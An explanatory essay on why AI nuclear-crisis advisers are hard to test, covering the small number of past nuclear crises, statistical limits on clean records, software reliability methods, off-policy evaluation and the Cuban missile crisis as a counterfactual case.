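# Testing AI Nuclear Advisers Without Real Nuclear Crises to Test Them On

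## What an AI nuclear adviser is and what testing one would require

An AI nuclear adviser is software that assesses a nuclear crisis, or proposes actions in one, for the people making the decisions. A nuclear crisis is a confrontation that involves at least one nuclear-armed state and could realistically lead to nuclear use. The adviser may use any technique, from hand-written rules to a large language model. It would work inside or alongside nuclear command and control, meaning the people, procedures and equipment through which a state detects an attack, decides on nuclear use and sends orders.

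Engineers normally test software of this kind on past cases whose right answers they know. But there have been few nuclear crises, and no two states have ever fought a nuclear war against each other. In a public debate on 24 January 2025, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, asked "what is the training data set that we would use for nuclear war?" and answered that, thankfully, there isn't one.

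The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) hosted the debate and published the transcript as *PONI Live Debate* (2025). The motion was that the United States should rely more on AI to enhance decision-making in its nuclear command, control and communications. Scharre opposed it. He argued that a machine-learning system gets its behaviour from examples and has effectively nothing to guide it in a situation unlike them, as a nuclear crisis would be. He worried most about a system that performs well through years of peace, so that its users come to trust it, and then fails in a crisis.

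Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official and congressional staffer, spoke for the motion. She argued that the military already uses AI across most of the nuclear command system, to design chips, process images and signals, and analyse missile-warning data. She also argued that an intercontinental missile gives the president perhaps 25 to 30 minutes, and that software that identifies the missile and works out its path sooner leaves more of that time for thinking. She added that AI can help planners model, exercise and wargame. She opposed giving automated systems the authority to release weapons. Neither speaker wanted a computer to decide on a launch, according to *ChatNC3*, Breaking Defense's news report on the event.

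Mineiro conceded that nobody has lived experience of using nuclear weapons to train a system on, and she hoped that would continue. But the work she had in mind was sorting huge volumes of data and recognizing patterns in them, which she distinguished from generative AI, the kind that produces open-ended text.

### Nothing to train on, nothing to test on

Scharre's question is about training, but people often take it to be about testing too. A system learns its behaviour from training data, while test data are separate cases with known answers, used to score the finished system. The claim that nobody has the examples to build a nuclear adviser is therefore different from the claim that nobody has the cases to score one.

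A system can lack real cases to train on without lacking real cases to test on, and vice versa. Developers write a rule-based system's behaviour as if/then statements, so it doesn't need past nuclear wars to learn from. But a rule such as "advise a higher alert level when these four indicators appear" has as few real cases to test it on as a neural network does.

Scharre also made the testing point later in the debate, when a questioner asked what would change his mind. Developers test self-driving cars on the real roads where they will later operate, he said, and the cars have had accidents on the way to becoming safe. Nuclear command has no equivalent place to test a system, and nobody could tolerate the accidents. Better training would not remove this objection, because it does not depend on how a system learns.

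A general-purpose language model partly escapes the first claim. Its training text includes histories of crises, memoirs, official doctrine and sixty-odd years of strategic theory, though no record of a nuclear war between two nuclear-armed sides. Some of this carries over to its answers. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) put 151 expert-written scenarios to eight leading models. They reran a small sample of the prompts with an added "None of the above" option, and two of the researchers read the 136 responses by hand. A quarter of the responses with China in the deciding role invoked its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. A model can learn that policy from documents, without any record of a nuclear war.

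How far general models escape this problem is open to dispute. In *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, the strategist Peter Singer (2026) argues that the open internet is a poor source of training data when accuracy matters this much, and that military records would not solve the problem because no two wars are the same. On the other hand, Scharre's statement that AI cannot adapt to novelty was too broad even in early 2025. It fits a narrow image classifier much better than a general model, which handles requests every day that match nothing in its training text.

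We know that general models cope with novelty because people can check their answers in programming or mathematics. Jensen and colleagues used scenarios with no correct answer, so they measured how each model's choices were distributed and how much those choices changed when the question was repeated. They made no claim about which choices were right. A model that has read everything about past crises may give excellent advice in the next one, but scoring it on past crises can't establish that.

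### Tasks and systems

The term "adviser" covers several jobs, some much easier to score than others. US doctrine divides nuclear command and control into five functions: monitoring the situation, planning, decision-making, managing the forces and directing them. An adviser would mostly help with the first three, and most of the proposals fall under five tasks.

| Task | Systems that might do it | What would settle whether the output was right |
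|---|---|---|
| Detect a launch | Rule-based system, classifier | Whether a missile left the ground |
| Fuse data from several sensors | Rule-based system, classifier | The true position and identity of each object |
| Summarise intelligence | Generative model | The original reports, for faithfulness; events themselves, for truth |
| Infer an adversary's intent | Classifier, generative model | What the adversary's leaders meant to do, which outsiders may learn decades later or never |
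| Recommend an action | Rule-based system, planning software, generative model | What would have followed from each option, when leaders can only take one |

Rule-based systems are the oldest of these. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023) traces American use back to the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment of the late 1950s, a computer network that correlated radar tracks of incoming bombers and cued fighters and missiles to intercept them. It counted as artificial intelligence at the time. A classifier is a machine-learning system that sorts inputs into set categories, such as missile or not missile. Planning software searches for the combination of actions that scores best against a goal its developers have specified, such as assigning interceptors to incoming warheads. Generative models produce text and other open-ended output, so a single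 model could in principle attempt every row of the table, including the last. These categories can overlap. For example, an AI agent might use a classifier to read an image and then write the recommendation itself.

It is hard to establish which AI systems states use, partly because experts mean different things by AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) reports that 30 specialists at a workshop broadly agreed that the US already used AI in early warning and signals processing. Seven months after the workshop, John Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures. Much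 of the difference probably comes from how they define AI, since the workshop counted rule-based data fusion as "classic AI".

The use of AI in nuclear systems is less clear outside the United States. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, lists AI functions in Chinese radars and early-warning platforms, but relies heavily on technical journals, media and industry reports because official Chinese and Indian documents give little detail. The Federation of American Scientists found it unclear from public reporting whether any generative models were part of US nuclear command.

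Scharre distinguishes between uses of AI by task. He would let computer vision look for mobile missile launchers, because people can say what a launcher looks like and check whether the software found one. He called predicting a surprise attack a terrible application, because the data do not exist and the right answer depends on context. The workshop participants reached a similar view. They thought AI was most useful where stakes are low, measures of success are clear and real data are available, and most dangerous where stakes are high and ground truth is scarce.

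### Verification, validation and ground truth

Ground truth is an independently known correct answer used to score an output. It matters for both verification, which is checking whether a system does what its specification says, and validation, which is checking whether it serves its purpose in real conditions of use. Engineers keep these checks separate. A system can pass verification but fail validation if its specification left out something that turns out to matter.

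A missile tracker's specification might require it to report a launch within a set number of seconds and predict the point of impact within a set distance. Engineers can verify much of this by feeding the software recorded or artificial sensor data and comparing the output with the requirement. They can then test the tracker during a scheduled launch. The US Air Force fires unarmed Minuteman III missiles for this kind of purpose, including one from Vandenberg in California on 29 October 2020. The launch crew know when and where the missile was launched and where it came down, so engineers can check whether the tracker reported the launch, how many seconds it took, and how far the predicted point of impact was from the actual one. After enough launches, they can calculate a detection rate and an average error.

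Foreign launches also provide test cases. China fired a missile into the Pacific in July 2026, its third such test there since the 1980s, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026). Other states could try their tracking systems on that flight, but they could check the results only roughly because China holds the precise flight data.

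Even so, the validation is incomplete. A test launch usually involves a single missile in calm conditions. A real attack might involve hundreds, with decoys and jamming, after the enemy had already destroyed some of the sensors. The tracker's engineers have to infer from test launches how it would perform in such an attack, but they at least start with a measured result from a real missile and can say which conditions differ.

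Suppose that on the fifth day of a standoff, an adviser recommends that the country raise its alert level. Reviewers can partly verify the recommendation by checking it against the specification, which might require the adviser to cite the reports it relied on, state its confidence and offer at least one less forceful alternative. Validating the advice is harder because there is no known correct answer to compare it with. If the leader raises the alert level and the adversary backs down, the alert may have caused the retreat, or the adversary may have already decided to withdraw and the alert nearly changed its mind. Nobody can rerun the fifth day without raising the alert level, and no test range can reproduce how a frightened adversary government would react.

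### Why advice matters when humans keep control

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will keep control of nuclear use. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a fact sheet last reviewed in July 2026, collects the statements of the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan.

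Pledges of human control over nuclear weapons differ on whether they cover advice. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, and the United States repeated the word "informing" in May 2026. Read literally, that word covers advice. The 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi covers only the decision itself. None of the pledges specifies what software may do in the lead-up to a decision, and the Arms Control Association finds no agreed definitions or guidelines. When the UN General Assembly voted in December 2025 on a resolution about AI in nuclear command, 118 states supported it, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states did, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*. Most recently, in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Presidents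 Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu (2026), in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This wording presupposes that AI will have some part in those decisions.

A state can fully keep any of these promises and still have software draft the assessment its leader reads. Shanahan worries less about the launch order than about everything that leads up to it. People who are stressed and short of time tend to over-trust machines, which psychologists call automation bias. An analyst may use a language model for a routine summary, well outside the formal nuclear system, and that summary may end up in a briefing whose readers do not know that AI shaped it. Scharre's example was the Patriot air-defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. Human operators were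 in the loop, but they did not understand the automation they were supervising.

Singer thinks these fears about leaders are overdone. He argues that politicians are confident in their own judgement and would neither hand over the most important decision of their lives nor blindly follow a machine's advice against their own view. He thinks authoritarian leaders would be even less willing. He is probably right about the final choice, but a president may still choose from three options that a computer drew up, and with a missile twenty minutes away there is little time to ask for others. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* also raises the possibility that algorithm-generated menus would omit more creative solutions.

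The quality of the advice matters, but some kinds of advice can't be checked against a known correct answer. Many people are especially uneasy about generative AI. Mineiro, the advocate in the debate, argued for pattern recognition and didn't address generative AI, and participants at the Federation of American Scientists' workshop saw more risk once they considered generative models. Scharre, the opponent, said that very complicated rule-based systems can also become too hard for their operators to understand and fail in unusual cases. A recommendation to raise the alert level is equally hard to evaluate whether it comes from a language model, a planning program or a list of rules written decades ago. This raises the question of whether the lack of real cases to test against is a reason to treat generative models differently from other AI.

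## How few nuclear crises there have been and what statistics allow from them

Scholars' counts of nuclear crises differ, partly because they define the term differently. The widest record is the International Crisis Behavior project, an academic database of confrontations between states. Its *Version 16* (2025) contains 512 crises between 1918 and 2021. Only some of these are relevant to nuclear use, because the database starts 27 years before the first nuclear weapon and includes crises of every sort.

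Matthew Kroenig, a political scientist at Georgetown University, drew on that project to study crises in which nuclear-armed states faced each other. His *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013) analyses 52 "nuclear crisis dyads", or pairs of opposing states. In *Survivability not Superiority* (2013), Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev point out that the data include each pair twice, once from each side. If the United States wins a crisis against the Soviet Union, the Soviet Union has lost it, so the second entry adds no information. That leaves 26 pairs from 20 crises, starting with the Korean War in 1950 and ending with the standoff that followed the attack on India's parliament in December 2001.

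Some of the 20 cases are doubtful. Higgins and colleagues note that France is listed in the 1961 Berlin Wall crisis with an arsenal of zero, and that the CIA did not think Israel had nuclear weapons during the Six-Day War of 1967. They would also drop the Congo crisis of 1964, in which the United States helped a Belgian rescue mission but never dealt directly with Soviet forces.

Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, political scientists who disagree with Kroenig about what nuclear weapons can achieve, count threats instead. For *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), they collected more than 200 military threats, by states with and without nuclear weapons, that demanded a change to the status quo. Their 2017 book covers only cases where a state clearly attempted nuclear coercion. Its chapter *Roadmap for Part III* (2017) requires at least one side to have made an explicit or implicit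 nuclear threat. An alert or a missile test can qualify, but neither is enough by itself to make a dispute a serious nuclear crisis. Trager, Beardsley and colleagues (2020), in an *H-Diplo* roundtable on the book, put the number of cases at 19. Sechser and Fuhrmann's *Brinkmanship Busts* (2017) classes nine of them as failures. The list is about as long as Kroenig's but contains different cases, including threats by Kim Jong Un, who came to power ten years after Kroenig's data end.

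| Source | What it counts | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Crisis Behavior | International crises of any kind | 1918–2021 | 512 |
| Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) | Military threats demanding a change | 1918–2001 | More than 200 |
| Kroenig | Crises between nuclear-armed states | 1950–2001 | 20 |
| Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017) | Serious attempts at nuclear coercion | Since 1945 | 19 |

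None of these sources covers the most recent crises. The media counted 135 Russian "nuclear threats" over Ukraine between February 2022 and the end of 2024. Perkovich (2026) finds that most were frightening allusions or gestures and involved no change in the readiness of Russia's nuclear forces. But he also finds evidence that Russian military leaders were preparing for the possible use of a nuclear weapon in late September and early October 2022. The war could therefore count as 135 cases or one, depending on whether a case requires evidence of such preparations.

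India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) calls this their most significant crisis in several decades. During the crisis, Pakistan announced a meeting of the authority that controls its nuclear weapons, and the BBC's *How real is the risk of nuclear war between India and Pakistan?* (2025) describes this as a calculated reminder. *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia* (Yusuf and Zeb, 2026) counts the crisis as the sixth militarised one between the two countries since their 1998 nuclear tests. It argues that these were not nuclear crises "per se", because there is no public evidence that Pakistan began preparing weapons for use in any of them. Yusuf was Pakistan's national security adviser from 2019 to 2022. The five cases the paper examines leave out the 1999 Kargil War, when, according to a former adviser to President Clinton, US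 intelligence knew Pakistan's army was readying nuclear-tipped missiles.

If a crisis counts as nuclear whenever nuclear use is a real possibility, the Ukraine crisis of autumn 2022 certainly counts and the India–Pakistan crisis of May 2025 probably does. Adding Ukraine and the four India–Pakistan crises since 2002 to Kroenig's list of 20 gives 25. A looser definition might give 40.

### Few crises and no nuclear wars

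No two nuclear-armed states have ever fought a nuclear war. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) calls this the "0-n problem", n being the usual symbol for the number of cases in a sample. The American bombing of Japan in 1945 is of little use as evidence because Japan had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

Historians can study how leaders behaved in 20 or 40 nuclear crises, and an AI adviser's developers can at least compare its output with what those leaders did. But no war between two nuclear powers has included a nuclear strike, so developers have no cases to compare with an adviser's recommended response to a single nuclear detonation. We don't know whether the nuclear exchange would stay limited after a limited strike, or whether the other side would recognise a pause as an offer to stop.

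The crises are also less useful as a test because none of them ended in nuclear war. A program asked to predict which of Kroenig's 20 crises would end in nuclear war could score 100% by answering "no" every time, and an excellent program could do no better. To tell the two programs apart, testers would need at least one crisis that ended in nuclear war.

Even simple questions have proved hard to settle with 20 cases. Kroenig found that the side with more nuclear weapons is more likely to win a crisis. Sechser and Fuhrmann, in the same journal issue, found that nuclear weapons give no advantage in making threats. Higgins and colleagues then reran Kroenig's analysis, keeping his judgement of every crisis. They found that a data error had made the uncertainty look too small, and that the usual correction for small samples was too weak. The original analysis gave a p-value of 0.003, meaning that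 a link at least this strong would appear about three times in a thousand if arsenal size made no difference. After both corrections, the p-value was 0.072, above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

According to Sechser and Fuhrmann's table, the side with more weapons won 10 of the 20 crises, the side with fewer won two, and eight had no winner. In a reply to Kroenig, they compared the 10 wins to a coin flip, which is unfair to him because most of the other crises had no winner. That dispute was about whether the side with the larger arsenal tends to win, and scholars can at least estimate the size of an arsenal. It is much harder to measure whether a particular adviser makes nuclear war less likely. Leo Keay, in RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, rightly describes nuclear theory as resting on "a thin empirical base".

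### Crises that differ in kind

Pooling the crises also assumes that they are alike. Bell and Macdonald (2019), in *How to Think About Nuclear Crises*, argue that crises fall into four types, depending on whether either side has a strong incentive to use nuclear weapons first and whether leaders can control how the crisis escalates.

| | Leaders can control escalation | Leaders have little control |
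|---|---|---|
| **Weak incentive to strike first** | "Stability-instability": lowest risk (India and China at Doklam, 2017) | "Brinkmanship": moderate risk, from events running out of control (Cuba, 1962) |
| **Strong incentive to strike first** | "Staircase": moderate risk, from a deliberate decision (Kargil, 1999) | "Firestorm": highest risk (a possible future crisis between the US and North Korea) |

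Good advice in one type of crisis may be terrible in another. At Kargil, Pakistan had made its limits fairly clear, and the two governments could talk to each other. India fought hard on its own side of the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir, but kept its aircraft from crossing, even though this meant more Indian casualties. Pakistan could see that India's aims were limited. In the Cuban missile crisis, official messages took six hours to deliver. American ships dropped depth charges near a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried nuclear torpedoes. Its commander took the explosions for an attack and ordered his officers to ready those torpedoes. An adviser that had learned from Kargil that limited force can send a clear message would have been dangerous in the Atlantic in 1962.

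Bell and Macdonald expect firestorms, the most dangerous type of nuclear crisis, to be the rarest, because leaders would enter one only when their most vital interests were at stake. Their example of a firestorm is a crisis that has not happened. We can therefore learn least from past crises about the type in which bad advice would matter most.

Scholars disagree about which type of crisis the best-documented case, the Cuban missile crisis, belongs to. In the exchange *Contrasting Views on How to Code a Nuclear Crisis* (2019), Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long argue that the United States had a real military incentive to strike first in 1962. They cite Carl Kaysen, a White House official who helped sketch such an attack in 1961 and later called it "a highly confident first strike". Bell and Macdonald had relied on a 1961 briefing that warned President Kennedy to expect some Soviet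 retaliation even after a surprise attack. Green and Long read the same briefing as evidence of American superiority, because the Soviet Union would have suffered so much more. If they are right, the Cuban crisis looks more like the type called a firestorm.

Green and Long also say that the balance of resolve (which side cares more and will risk more) is "basically impossible to code ex ante", or before the outcome is known, which is when an adviser would have to judge it. Specialists with access to the archives still cannot agree on the Cuban missile crisis after more than fifty years, so testers can't easily label a crisis and then check whether an adviser handled that type well.

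### What a clean record could show

Suppose, generously, that one adviser had taken part in all 20 of Kroenig's crises, none of which ended in nuclear war. Let p be the chance that a crisis ends in nuclear war when leaders use this adviser. Assume for now that p is the same in every crisis and that the crises are independent, like repeated throws of one die.

The chance of getting through one crisis without a nuclear war is 1 − p, so the chance of getting through n of them is (1 − p)^n. A high value of p makes a long clean run unlikely. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would produce a run this clean less than 5% of the time. The highest value that survives is the one that solves

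(1 − p)^n = 0.05

The exact solution is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n when p is small. This is because taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p.

If an adviser were used in all 20 crises on Kroenig's list and none ended in nuclear war, the 95% upper limit on the risk of nuclear war per crisis would be 13.9%. The true risk could still be roughly one in seven. Disputes over how to count crises make little difference, since the limit is 11% with 25 crises and 7% with 40. Even 512 nuclear crises without a nuclear war, one for every crisis of any kind in the International Crisis Behavior data, would leave a risk of 0.6% possible.

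Showing that the risk of nuclear war is below 1 in 1,000 per crisis would take about 3,000 crises without a nuclear war. Kroenig's 20 crises occurred over 52 years, and at that rate 3,000 would take about 7,800 years.

These are upper limits, and the true risk could be far lower. Most people would say they know something about the adviser before its first crisis. Bayesian statistics lets them include that knowledge as a "prior", a description of how likely they think each value of p is before seeing any cases. The Beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), is a convenient family of priors with an average of a/(a + b). After n crises without a war, Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a, b + n), and the average estimate of the risk falls to a/(a + b + n).

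Someone who considers every value of p equally likely has a Beta(1, 1) prior and starts with an average risk of 50%. After 20 clean crises, the average falls to 1/22, or 4.5%. Someone more confident in the adviser might start with Beta(1, 99), an average risk of 1%. After the same 20 crises, their estimate has barely changed, falling to 1/120, or 0.8%. The first person's estimate is still more than five times the second's.

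The Beta(1, 99) prior is also a stronger assumption than it looks. It is equivalent to starting with Beta(1, 1) and then watching the adviser handle 98 crises without a failure, which is about five times as many crises as Kroenig found in half a century.

Choosing between two advisers is harder still. Suppose that one carries a 1% risk of nuclear war per crisis and the other 2%. The better one would get through 20 crises without a war 82% of the time, and the worse one 67% of the time. If both did so, nobody could tell which was which. A standard test, with a 5% chance of seeing a difference that isn't there and an 80% chance of finding one that is, needs this many crises for each adviser:

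n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98) / 0.01² ≈ 2,300

In a trial of that size, we should expect about 23 nuclear wars under the better adviser and 46 under the worse one. Nobody could run such a trial, but halving the risk of nuclear war would make an adviser worth having.

### Why the real position is worse

The calculation assumed that the crises were independent, but most involved the same few countries. The Soviet Union was on one side in 15 of Kroenig's 20 crises, and India and Pakistan faced each other in four of the remaining five. Often one crisis grew out of another. Green and Long describe the Cuban missile crisis as the climax of the confrontation over Berlin, which had already produced two crises on the list. Leaders also learn from earlier crises. Yusuf and Zeb argue that Pakistan came out of the 2001–02 standoff more confident that the United States would step in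 to restrain India, an assumption it took into later crises.

When cases resemble each other, each new one adds less information. If the 20 crises contained only as much independent information as 10, the upper limit on the risk would rise from 14% to 26%. With only as much as five, it would be 45%. Nobody knows how many independent cases the 20 crises are equivalent to. The assumption of a constant p is also doubtful, because Bell and Macdonald's four types of crisis differ so much in risk. Even if nothing went wrong in 20 crises of the safest type, that record would be very weak evidence about the risk in a firestorm crisis.

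The biggest problem is that no current AI adviser took part in any of these crises. The clean record is due to Kennedy, Khrushchev, Vajpayee, Musharraf and the people around them, and probably in part to luck. For a new adviser n is zero, so the formula gives an upper limit of 100%. Crises that people survived without the software don't show that it is safe, just as a driver's years without an accident don't show that a self-driving car is safe.

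The record would also build up slowly after a state adopted an adviser. At Kroenig's rate, a new crisis between nuclear powers occurs about every two and a half years. Developers replace or retrain software much more often than that, and after any substantial change the old record may no longer apply. Testers could look for extra data in false alarms, which are more common than crises. Even then, a peaceful ending would not show that the advice was good.

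### The same limit in aircraft and reactors

Engineers faced this problem with aircraft software decades ago. Airliner safety rules call for a system to have fewer than about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight, or about 114,000 years. In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing could not show that software meets such a standard, even with many copies running side by side.

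Butler and Finelli also considered having separate teams write several versions of a program and combining their outputs by vote. This does not reduce the testing needed, because showing that the versions fail independently takes as much testing as showing directly that the whole system is reliable. If three advisers each gave disastrous advice in 1% of crises, and their mistakes were independent, all three would fail together in only one crisis in a million. But programs written separately often fail on the same difficult inputs.

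In the same year, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, of City University in London, reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They showed that if software has run for some period without failing, and the assessor has no other reason to trust it, the chance that it will run for the same period again without failing is about even. Likewise, under the Beta(1, 1) prior, an adviser that has come through 20 crises without a nuclear war has a 21 in 41 chance, or 51%, of coming through the next 20 without one.

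They argued that tests alone can't justify confidence in extremely low failure rates, so much of that confidence has to come from elsewhere, such as a simple design or a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification. They did not conclude that nobody should ever trust critical software, which airliners and nuclear reactors rely on every day.

In 2011, Peter Bishop, Robin Bloomfield and colleagues set out a way to combine such grounds with a modest number of tests, now known as conservative Bayesian inference. An assessor makes one limited statement, such as "I am 90% sure that the risk is no more than 1 in 1,000", instead of supplying a complete prior, which few people could defend. The method then uses the most pessimistic prior consistent with that statement.

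After 20 clean crises, that statement gives an average risk of at most about 0.3%, far below the 4.5% from the Beta(1, 1) prior. But if the assessor is only 50% sure, the bound rises to about 1.4%. Most of the reassurance comes from the assessor's confidence before the first crisis, which the method can't supply. Engineers could base that confidence in a missile tracker on a precise specification and test launches, but it is hard to see what would make anyone 90% sure that an adviser on whether to raise the alert level has a risk below 1 in 1,000.

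## Why the outcome of a crisis does not show which advice was right

More crises would allow a more precise estimate of how often war follows when leaders use an AI adviser, but they would not show which advice was right, because nobody can rerun a crisis with a different decision.

### The action nobody took

A clinical trial gives some patients a drug and others a placebo, so that each group shows roughly what would have happened to the other. In a crisis, the leader chooses one option, and the data never include the result of the rejected option, which statisticians call a counterfactual.

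The operators of a film website have a milder version of the problem. They can see whether a viewer watched the film their software suggested, but not whether the viewer would have watched a different one. Engineers can still score new software on old decisions, usually with a method called inverse propensity scoring. It gives each past outcome more weight if the new system was likelier than the old one to choose the action that led to it. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, give the formula, which can be written as

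V = (1/n) × Σ [π(a|x) / π₀(a|x)] × r

The sum runs over n past decisions. For a nuclear adviser, x is the situation, a is the action the leader took and r is a score for the result. π₀(a|x) is the chance that the leader would take that action in that situation, and π(a|x) is the chance that the new adviser would recommend it. V estimates what the average score would have been if leaders had always followed the adviser.

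Suppose a state had records of 100 similar crises. Its leaders chose a blockade in 80 and an air strike in 20, which matched their underlying chances of choosing each. War was avoided after 76 of the blockades and 10 of the strikes. A new adviser would recommend a blockade 40% of the time and a strike 60% of the time. Each blockade then gets a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, and each strike a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3. If peace scores 1 and war scores 0, the adviser's score is (76 × 0.5 + 10 × 3)/100 = 0.68. The adviser would therefore have kept the peace in an estimated 68% of crises, compared with the leaders' 86%.

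Now suppose that the leaders chose a blockade all 100 times, and 95 of the crises ended without war. Each blockade gets a weight of 0.4, and there are no strikes to weight. The estimate is 95 × 0.4/100 = 0.38, which looks like a 62% chance of war. But if testers instead score peace as 0 and war as −1, the same adviser and record give an estimate of −0.02, which looks like a 2% chance of war. The true figure could be anywhere from 2% to 62%, because the record doesn't show how often strikes lead to war.

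Sachdeva and colleagues prove that the error equals the average score the untried actions would have received, multiplied by how often the new system would choose them, with the sign reversed. More data of the same kind do not reduce this error. In their example, scores run from −1 to 0, and even with unlimited data, a learning method could pick a system that scores −0.7 over one that scores −0.1.

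Sachdeva and colleagues examine three remedies for the lack of data on untried actions. Engineers can forbid the new system from taking those actions, but an adviser under that rule could never suggest a good new idea. Engineers can also predict the results of untried actions. *DOLCE* (2025), a later paper on the same method, points out that those predictions have to be accurate, which is hard in practice. For a nuclear adviser, accurate predictions would require already knowing how the adversary would have reacted. The third remedy is to consider only systems that rarely choose untried actions. This worked particularly well in Sachdeva and colleagues' experiments, but a nuclear adviser that met this condition would mostly repeat what leaders had already done, so its score would be weak evidence of whether it improved on their decisions.

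The formula also needs π₀, the chance that the leader would have taken each action. Websites can log that figure, but nobody can state it for President Kennedy in October 1962. On the first day of the Cuban missile crisis, he was certain that the United States should at least destroy the known Soviet missiles, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the record, October 16*. Four days later he was ready to order a blockade. For an adviser certain to recommend the blockade, the weight on that decision is 1.25 if Kennedy had an 80% chance of choosing it and 5 if he had a 20% chance.

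A crisis also involves a series of decisions, and their weights multiply. If an adviser was twice as likely as Kennedy to choose the action he took on each of 13 days, the crisis would get a weight of 2^13, or 8,192, and would far outweigh every other crisis in the record. *Doubly Robust Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation with Large Action Spaces* (2023) identifies widely varying weights as the method's main source of instability, even when every action has some chance of appearing in the data.

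### Blockade or air strike in October 1962

Scholars have studied the Cuban missile crisis more intensely than any other nuclear crisis (Katzenstein, 2025, *The Missiles of 1962*), so historians have a better chance of working out what the rejected advice would have led to there than in any other case. On 14 October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet missile bases in Cuba. Some of Kennedy's advisers wanted a naval blockade to stop more missiles arriving, followed by negotiations. Others wanted an air strike on the missiles already there. Kennedy announced a blockade on 22 October, and six days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles.

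The JFK Library's *Minutes of the 505th Meeting of the National Security Council* show the advisers arguing both cases in front of Kennedy on 20 October. The CIA reported that 16 missiles were operational and that their crews could fire them about 18 hours after deciding to. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, said the planned strike of 800 sorties would kill several thousand Russians, destroy two-thirds of the missiles at best and probably lead to an invasion. He feared it could escalate to general war. General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, replied that this was the last chance to destroy the missiles before Soviet troops camouflaged them. He thought leaving them in place was riskier than attacking them. John McCone, the CIA's director, admitted that nobody knew for certain whether any nuclear warheads had reached Cuba.

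Using Soviet documents, the National Security Archive (2013) counts 98 Soviet tactical nuclear warheads in Cuba, meant for use in battle, in addition to those for the longer-range missiles. Eighty were for cruise missiles, 12 for short-range rockets and six for bombers. American intelligence detected none of them, and its analysts mistook the nuclear cruise missiles for conventional coastal defences. McNamara had told the meeting that there were 6,000 to 8,000 Soviet personnel on the island, but there were almost 43,000. He and other former officials learned about the tactical weapons at a conference in Havana in 1992.

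Advice to launch an air strike during the Cuban Missile Crisis was probably bad. Allison (2012), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 50*, writes that an air strike and invasion would probably have triggered a nuclear response against American troops, and that the resulting war might have killed more than 200 million people. But this judgement rests on a chain of events that never happened, and historians still dispute parts of it.

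Kennedy and his military advisers considered different strikes on Cuba, so it is unclear which one to judge. On 20 October Kennedy wanted plans for hitting only the missiles, but four days earlier the Joint Chiefs had agreed that they would rather do nothing than limit a strike to the medium-range missiles, according to the University of Virginia Press' *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*. Taylor and McNamara expected any strike to lead to an invasion, but the first troops might have landed up to seven days after it. Khrushchev could have backed down or retaliated in that time.

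Historians also disagree about whether Soviet commanders in Cuba could have used the tactical weapons on their own authority. General Anatoly Gribkov, who helped plan the deployment, said they had received oral permission, but the Soviet defence minister never signed the draft order. On 27 October Moscow forbade them to use the weapons without its approval. The National Security Archive reads that order as a sign that the commanders had expected to use them, and concludes that they very probably would have done so against a landing. *The Cuban Missile Crisis* (Norris, 2012) says that Khrushchev had given his general permission to use them if Cuba was invaded and contact with Moscow was lost, but withdrew it after Kennedy's speech on the evening of 22 October. Sergey Radchenko and Vladislav Zubok, in a 2023 article excerpted by Current (2023), doubt that the commanders ever had permission.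 If Norris is right, the answer might even depend on the hour of an attack, because Kennedy had told the air force to be ready to strike on the morning of 22 October, before Khrushchev withdrew permission.

Even if Soviet troops had used a tactical weapon, nobody knows what would have followed. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who favoured the strike, expected the Soviet Union to respond by destroying American missiles in Turkey, and the United States to destroy a missile base inside the Soviet Union in return. When someone asked what would happen after that, he said he hoped that "cooler heads will prevail".

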